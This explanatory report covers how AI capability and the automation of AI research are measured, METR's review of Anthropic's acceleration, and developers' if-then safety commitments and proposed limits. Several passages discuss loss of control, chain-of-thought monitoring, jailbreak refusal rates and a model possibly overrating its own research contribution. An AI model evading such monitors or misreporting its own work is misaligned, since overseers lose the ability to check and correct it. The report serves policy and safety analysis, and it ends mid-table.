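These small differences add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91. One plausible reason small gains could bring new abilities is that a good model already predicts the easy tokens, such as common words and closing brackets, so further improvement has to come from harder ones. Predicting those may require the model to work out what a program does.

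Pachocki's best example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for over a year. Then it moved to a model at about 0.76, which began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

That history doesn't show that a given score causes a given ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that many things about the models were improving at the same time. He also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't obvious beforehand. OpenAI doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says it may not be testing for it. A developer can tell from the score that the next model may be different, but not whether the difference will be in biology,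 hacking or something nobody has thought of.

Log-perplexity also doesn't reflect much of the improvement that comes after a model has learned to predict text. According to thezvi, OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a temporary improvement with GPT-4.5. METR's time-horizon estimates, however, rose from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Most of that progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and log-perplexity measures the effects of neither.

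Outsiders can't easily check or compare the figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI calculates them on a fixed, private sample of its own code. How well a model predicts one company's code may be a poor measure of what it knows about viruses. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

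Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's average three, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 mean that the models predict each character equally well. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the private sample. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, roughly the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead of per token. They would still need a shared sample that none of them had used in training.

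Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Any text contains unpredictable details, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, so even a perfect model couldn't reach zero. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that smaller gains will represent larger leaps as models approach this minimum. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

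PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports another objection, from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. OpenAI calls log-perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other tests, including as a basis for shared limits on development. In a safety review, its most defensible use is to decide when to run the full set of capability tests. A sharp fall in log-perplexity is a good reason to run them early, but a steady score does not justify delaying them if the model's reasoning has improved.

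### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

OpenAI's own history shows how differently an average and a single ability can behave. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described how it had predicted GPT-4's final log-perplexity on internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where *C* is computing power, *c* is the estimated floor, and *a* and *b* come from the smaller models, with *b* negative. The forecast was accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming exercises, but some abilities were harder to foresee. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

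A model's test score can jump suddenly even if the model itself changes gradually. If the steps in AISI's 32-step network attack were equally hard and any failure ended the attack, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 98% would raise the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 52%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps result from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. The jump in completed attacks still matters, because the victim of a cyberattack cares whether the whole attack succeeds.

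Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict sudden jumps in ability in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used existing benchmark scores from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. They reduced these scores to a few measures of general ability, then fitted an S-shaped curve between those measures and success on a harder task. The results of weaker models often predicted those of stronger ones, even for abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. The method could also predict from simpler tests how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

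The method is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities that no model has yet. If every model scores zero, countless curves fit the data equally well but predict different dates for the first success. The forecaster needs either tests that give partial credit or a few early successes.

Later work used similar methods to predict the performance of models that did not exist yet. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at that time, solved about 81%. This was a respectable forecast for a public benchmark on which earlier models had already made much progress.

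Forecasters also estimate time horizons from a single index of general ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and Naam describes a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on it corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models could do 30-to-40-hour tasks. METR's new measurements were close to this, at about a working week.

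Forecasts based on an index can still fail when developers change how they train models. Epoch found that progress on its index sped up around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A forecast that started from the original GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and assumed a doubling time of 207 days would have predicted about 66 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was more than three times as high.

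### How past forecasts fared

Expert panels have often underestimated progress on tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

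A single surprise doesn't prove that a probability was wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But the institute found the same tendency on other AI benchmarks in the tournament, so bad luck is a poor explanation. In 2026, the institute again concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

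The institute's 2025 study of biological risk is more directly relevant to safety reviews. Most of the experts it surveyed did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. Most of the experts had underestimated existing models, which suggests that a developer should test its current models before asking anyone to forecast the next ones.

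Extrapolating from a recent trend can also underestimate future capabilities. Researchers using data up to April 2026 estimated how long a task models could complete without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026. Astra scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, so the full range is 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes exceeds the 2028 forecast. Since monitors rely on written reasoning, a developer that trusted the forecast would have had much less time than it expected to find another way of monitoring its models.

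Forecasters have also been surprised by how much AI speeds up AI research. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but METR's assessment of Anthropic put it at about two times.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, contains the best-known overestimate. In its fast version, models could by now complete software tasks that take people months. METR's latest figure is about a week, and Naam finds an even larger gap between the scenario and companies' real research tasks. The scenario's forecasters had expected some difference between benchmarks and real work, and they have since revised their forecasts.

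In 2024, Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would reach particular scores on the company's own tests, for the paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al.). This kind of forecast is more useful for safety reviews because it gives a developer a date to prepare for, and an outsider can later check it without arguing about what counts as dangerous. But to check it properly, somebody has to keep running the old tests on new models, even after the company has replaced those tests with harder ones.

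## How is the automation of AI research measured?

A forecast based on a doubling time assumes that developers will keep improving their models at the same rate. AI that is good at AI research could make that assumption wrong, because each new model would help developers build the next one sooner.

Automating AI research would leave less time for every other kind of review. Suppose a model's time horizon doubles every 122 days, so it grows 2.8-fold between six-monthly reviews. If AI then doubled the pace of research, the horizon would grow about eightfold in the same six months. The developer would have to set its alert thresholds much lower or review its models twice as often, and a laboratory trial with human participants would still take months. OpenAI tracks AI's ability to automate this research for a similar reason, and also because it fears people could lose control of the AI.

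### The thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI calls the capability AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI requires stronger security at this level, but treats it mainly as a warning that the company should already have made progress on safeguards for the next level.

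A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as evidence either an agent that is better than any human research scientist or an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. In the second case, the company must be able to sustain that pace for several months. If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

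OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, and the delay could be serious. Its example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation. At that pace, if the company waited three months to be sure, it would build about three generations. The same progress would have taken it more than a year in 2024.

Anthropic's threshold is lower. Zinner explains that a company can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 is not close to doing. The other is to make, or expect to make, as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, as opposed to new staff or more computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

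Anthropic's policy adds that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Treating the two as the same causes much of the confusion about automated research.

### Why faster work doesn't mean equally fast progress

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why they differ. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

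S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 days remain, perhaps because researchers are waiting for a training run or deciding what to try next. The project now takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI does that share ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
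|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

AI that works ten times faster than people would have to take over about 89% of the work to reach the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold. A developer could therefore go from a modest speed-up to a dramatic one by automating the last few tasks that only people can do.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which isn't quite true. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Some of those extra experiments may lead to discoveries that nobody would otherwise have made, while others will only use up computing power.

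### Benchmark tasks

The simplest way to measure automated research is to give models research tasks and score the results. Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model. On METR's latest tasks, models can do work that would take a skilled person about a week. But in these tests somebody has already chosen a worthwhile question and decided what counts as an answer, and these may be the hardest parts of research to automate.

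An agent given the research question behind an unpublished paper might do all the engineering correctly and still reach a result that the paper's authors would reject. It could score well on many benchmarks for the engineering alone.

A benchmark score also doesn't show how much supervision an agent would need in everyday research. An agent is very useful if it saves a researcher six hours and she spends ten minutes correcting it, but it saves her little time if she has to watch it all day in case it goes wrong.

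According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. A claim to have built one would be hard to judge without knowing how often people had to step in and for how long.

### Code and "led" research

Developers can also measure how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May. These figures come from real work, but they measure the amount of code rather than its quality, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

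Even if all of that code were useful, writing it is only part of research. If coding had taken 30% of the researchers' time and became eight times faster, their research as a whole would be only about 1.4 times faster, by Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, so the score would be too high if they overestimated their own contribution or that of a related model.

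The share of research that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% of research that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have become only about 1.35 times faster. Research could also be much faster with an index of zero, if Claude helped with everything but led nothing. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that most of the acceleration so far has come from Claude helping with work it doesn't lead.

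The index is therefore more useful for judging how much people are still involved than how fast a company is progressing. Benjamin Todd has extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year, as thezvi notes. But Anthropic probably handed over the easiest work first, so the rest may take longer.

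### What researchers say about their own productivity

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is quick, but people are bad at judging this. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers completed 245 tasks in projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025) reports that the developers expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but that they had taken 19% longer with the tools.

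The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps now. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up. Repeating the trial has become difficult because developers no longer want to work without AI, as the control group must. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), METR believes AI is making developers more productive but can't reliably measure the gain with this design.

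METR therefore gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. In October 2026, they said on average the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could in principle be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and didn't affect the rest, overall progress would be about twice as fast.

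### METR's measurement of overall progress

A developer can measure how fast its models are improving instead of adding up tasks or lines of code. This measure captures everything that affects research, even the time people spend waiting for computers. But it can't by itself show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

METR used this approach for its report on Anthropic, which was based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, it could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

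METR found that the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

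The confidence interval reflects possible errors in each model's score, but not METR's choice of which models to include. Brinsa notes that the estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a more specific objection from Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off improvement. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate, which is Ord's estimate.

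The best evidence against Mythos having caused a one-off jump comes from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Progress should have slowed again after a one-off jump, but these models continued the faster trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the evidence that Anthropic redacted made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check that.

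Two other problems could make the acceleration look larger than it is. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller compared with other companies' progress than with its own past progress, so part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

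### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff don't agree on the share.

METR based its conclusion about the acceleration partly on the weakness of other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it doubts that they can explain why the faster pace has lasted. Progress also sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits with AI being a cause. However, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

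Progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This new way of building models could have sped up progress even if no AI had helped with the research. A developer that looked only at how fast scores were rising might wrongly conclude that its models had begun to improve themselves.

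### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

Until November, Anthropic maintained that it had not met its threshold. The published estimates of how much its progress had sped up are close together:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
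| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's report, November 2026 | About 1.9 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included data from newer, unreleased models. The August report also covered models only up to mid-July, while METR's main conclusion is about October. Anthropic could therefore have been below the threshold in the summer and at or near it in the autumn.

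The statement in the public August report was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. The report omitted how close the result was, and the measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

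The definitions differ as well. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with the company's pace before October 2025. Anthropic's policy also compares the current pace with how fast the company would be moving now without significant help from AI, and with the fastest long period of progress it has seen without such help. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress has tripled and AI is responsible for the same share of the increase, the figure is about 2.1.

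METR's central estimates therefore don't settle whether Anthropic met the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic declared the threshold met, but based this on forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

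### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Automation could double the pace of AI research once without causing it to keep doubling. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much each new model helps with research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose it takes a company 12 months to build a new model, which then makes research 30% faster. If the following model takes 40% more work to build, it will take almost 13 months (12 × 1.4/1.3), so progress slows down despite the faster research. If it takes only 10% more work, it will take about 10 months. If each later model also makes research another 30% faster and takes 10% more work than the last, the next two will take about 8.6 and 7.3 months. This second case is the strongest form of recursive self-improvement, in which progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

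METR looked for limits in computing power, data and new ideas for algorithms, and found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this because its view changed several times as it received more information. The benchmark scores show that Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, but a year of data is too short to tell whether the pace is still rising or has steadied at a higher level.

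The scenario *AI 2027* placed this degree of research speed-up in early 2027, so on METR's figures Anthropic is a few months ahead of it. But the scenario overestimated the length of the tasks models could complete by now. If both comparisons are right, AI can speed up research considerably before it can work alone for months, and a developer that monitors only for AI that can do research autonomously could miss much of the acceleration.

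A developer might also notice an acceleration too late. Zinner compared successive versions of Anthropic's share prospectus and found that in October 2026 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. Global News reported on 30 November that Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new model can help build its successors. The wait applies whether or not anyone has noticed an acceleration. It would add 50% to the development time of a model generation that takes four weeks, but only about 4% to one that takes a year.

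## What obliges a developer to act on a result, or on a forecast?

Most of the rules that connect a test result to an action are ones that developers set for themselves and can end whenever they like, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule. A developer publishes a promise about what it will do if a model reaches a certain level, and later judges for itself whether it kept it. Governments have only recently begun to add duties that a company can't drop.

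In an if-then commitment, a developer promises a specific response to a capability before any model has that capability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company won't release the model until its filters have withstood expert attackers.

People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all, can still agree on what to do if it does. Promising that response also requires little of a company at first, because no model yet has the capability. A company that waits until one does has to decide when its product is finished and rivals are about to release theirs. If the company writes down its response early, staff also know which safeguards to start building.

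Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that these commitments are often vague and come with little justification. He compares them to a rough first version of a software product, released early so that the company can find and fix its faults. The alternative is to wait for research on AI risk to mature, which he thinks could easily take decades. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually answer them.

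This is a good defence of a vague first version, but a weaker one if the policy is still vague when the capability arrives. The freedom to revise also lets a company remove a promise just as it becomes hard to keep. Competition makes that tempting, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to rivals.

### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains one of the strongest if-then commitments any developer has published. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI included guidelines for the High standard but left the Critical standard for later, saying it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

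Astra became that capable in the summer of 2026, while the 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI worked out what the Critical level required as it went along, in a series of announcements.

| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | What it had specified publicly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical capability can't be ruled out | A list of stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encryption of the model's weights |
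| 18 August | May be Critical | More detailed rules on isolation and monitoring in research |
| 1 September | Critical | Two dangers that safeguards must cover, misuse and unauthorised action by the model, and in general terms what the safeguards must achieve |

By the time OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it had set requirements for security, misuse and the model's own conduct, but in very different levels of detail. The security rules are concrete enough for an engineer to check. For example, OpenAI designed its network controls so that an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service can't use that access alone to reach the internet or other internal networks. The standard for misuse is much looser. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems. For the model's own conduct, OpenAI asks for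 "a very high standard for alignment" and for monitoring that can quickly contain unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's ordinary procedure calls for a pass mark for each safeguard, but the announcement of 1 September gives a test result without one. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got past the model, leaving separate filters to stop it. Without a pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted a lower rate, such as 80%. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a separate Critical standard.

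In August, OpenAI paused the work that didn't meet the new controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described OpenAI as slowing development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework's instruction is to halt development.

OpenAI could reply that the instruction applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that it didn't conclude Astra had done so until 1 September, after it had described the safeguards. That reading fits the wording, but it would let a developer put off the duty to halt by delaying the formal finding. Astra was probably about as good at hacking in early August as it was in September, though OpenAI knew less about its abilities then.

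OpenAI has also been stricter elsewhere. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Under the same rule, the halt clause would have taken effect on 7 August.

The commitment still did some good. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and put new controls in place before formally classifying the model. But the commitment didn't settle in advance how OpenAI would respond. OpenAI wrote most of its public requirements in the 25 days after it first suspected the capability, under the commercial pressure that an if-then commitment is supposed to avoid. This is a poor record by Karnofsky's test. The framework was more than 16 months old when OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and the most important question it had left open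 was still unresolved at the start of August.

Some of the summer's pauses didn't depend on the framework's thresholds. OpenAI stopped work after the break-in at Hugging Face, even though it had not rated the models involved Critical. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's explanation for the slowdown. He wrote that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if it felt that capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. This promise is broad enough to cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but it depends on what OpenAI's leaders feel, so nobody else can show that they have broken it.

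### Anthropic's changing promises

In 2023 Anthropic made a promise that would have prevented the problem OpenAI faced with Astra. Its policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's models were then at ASL-2, and it had also defined ASL-3. It committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to doing the same for each later level, so that it would always know what the next level required before it had a model that might need it.

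Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its original promise to define the next level, ASL-4, beforehand. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had changed the levels into sets of safety measures and removed that requirement. Anthropic also noted that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, however, the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which would show that a model was getting close to those thresholds, and these were missing.

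Anthropic had changed its policy seven months earlier, so it hadn't broken it. It had followed its own procedure for changes, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete complained partly that the change was hard to find. Anthropic's list of past versions didn't mention it among the major changes, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. A reader who remembered the promise from 2023 could easily have thought it still applied.

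Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under version 3 of its policy it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

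The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company doesn't remove the danger if a rival reaches the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards. But a company far ahead of its rivals can stop for a while without losing its lead. The new condition cancels the pledge in a close race, when a pause could put the company behind and when it is most tempted to rush its safety work. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

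A safety researcher at a leading AI company had predicted something like this in February 2024. The researcher told Obsolete's reporter that voluntary rules would work only until companies got close to human-level AI and competition took over. In June 2026, the technology blog Tech Trenches made a related criticism of a different Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

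Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This if-then commitment doesn't include a test for whether its condition has been met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

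The events of 2026 weaken the claim that a company can't stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI stopped important work several times without any agreement from its rivals and still released one of the strongest models of the year. Anthropic later delayed its own training. These pauses lasted weeks, so they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

### When a rival is less careful

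OpenAI's framework also makes an allowance for competition. If another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
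- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The clause is based on marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If anyone can download a model that helps with a known biological weapon, a strict filter on ChatGPT prevents less harm than it did before and may mostly inconvenience honest biologists.

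The obligation to be more protective than the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, and it works fairly well between two companies. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a comparable model at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. The rival couldn't then use a similar clause to go below 4, because OpenAI would still be more careful. But if a third company released its model at 1, both of the others could drop to 2. The least careful developer would determine how far all the others could lower their safeguards, unless the first condition prevented it.

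That first condition is therefore the important one, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. This is difficult to judge because each company could argue that its own change makes little difference, even though several such changes together could greatly increase the risk. A second dangerous model also gives attackers another set of filters to try to get past, and it may be better than the first at the step where they were stuck.

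OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in any of its August and September announcements about Astra. But its safety group also weighs the risk from other companies' models in every ordinary review, and the duty to announce an adjustment doesn't obviously apply there. A careless rival could therefore influence a release without the public learning of it.

Anthropic can decline to pause if a rival is close behind, which is a looser condition than the one OpenAI sets for lowering its safeguards. OpenAI can lower them only if a rival has already developed or released a dangerous model without comparable protections.

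### Shared limits on capability

In November 2026 both companies proposed rules that would also bind their competitors. If every developer had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping.

Anews reports that Jakub Pachocki, in his 22 November essay, called on developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before anyone crosses each threshold. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this in a short statement proposing two principles.

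The first is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. It goes further than an ordinary if-then commitment because it would apply even to an AI with exactly the right goals. OpenAI argues that something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

The second principle is that a developer must show it has sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold. At the first threshold, it should show that the model can be monitored, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by log-perplexity.

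Altman and Brockman want common rules partly because of what OpenAI lost by pausing in September, and partly because they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies have similar standards. But as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes, their statement doesn't specify where the first threshold lies, when the rule should start or who would enforce it. So far, they have proposed writing an if-then commitment without defining either the condition or the response it would require.

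OpenAI could already fill in part of the "then" by proposing a minimum score on its own monitorability tests and a rule that monitorability must not fall from one generation to the next. The second rule would have counted against OpenAI's own Astra, which was generally harder than Sol to monitor from its chain of thought alone. That makes monitorability a more honest choice for the first test than one OpenAI's models already pass easily. The effect would depend heavily on whether the threshold is just above today's models or far enough ahead that several more generations could come before it is reached.

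### A legal waiting period

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day as Altman and Brockman. He wants a law, because one company that ignores a voluntary standard can endanger everyone even if all the others follow it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the main parts. Developers would assess the risks from a model's alignment, monitoring and security before they trained it or used it internally. A government agency or a licensed outside organisation would test models, and regulators could block a release, or even training and internal use. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would also forbid developers from training or deploying a model beyond set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

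The most unusual part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after a developer finished a significantly more capable model, nobody could use that model in research to improve future ones.

The wait doesn't cost its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the previous one, and the wait lasts *W* days. The work that researchers do during the wait would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the delay is

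*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| How much faster the new model makes research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
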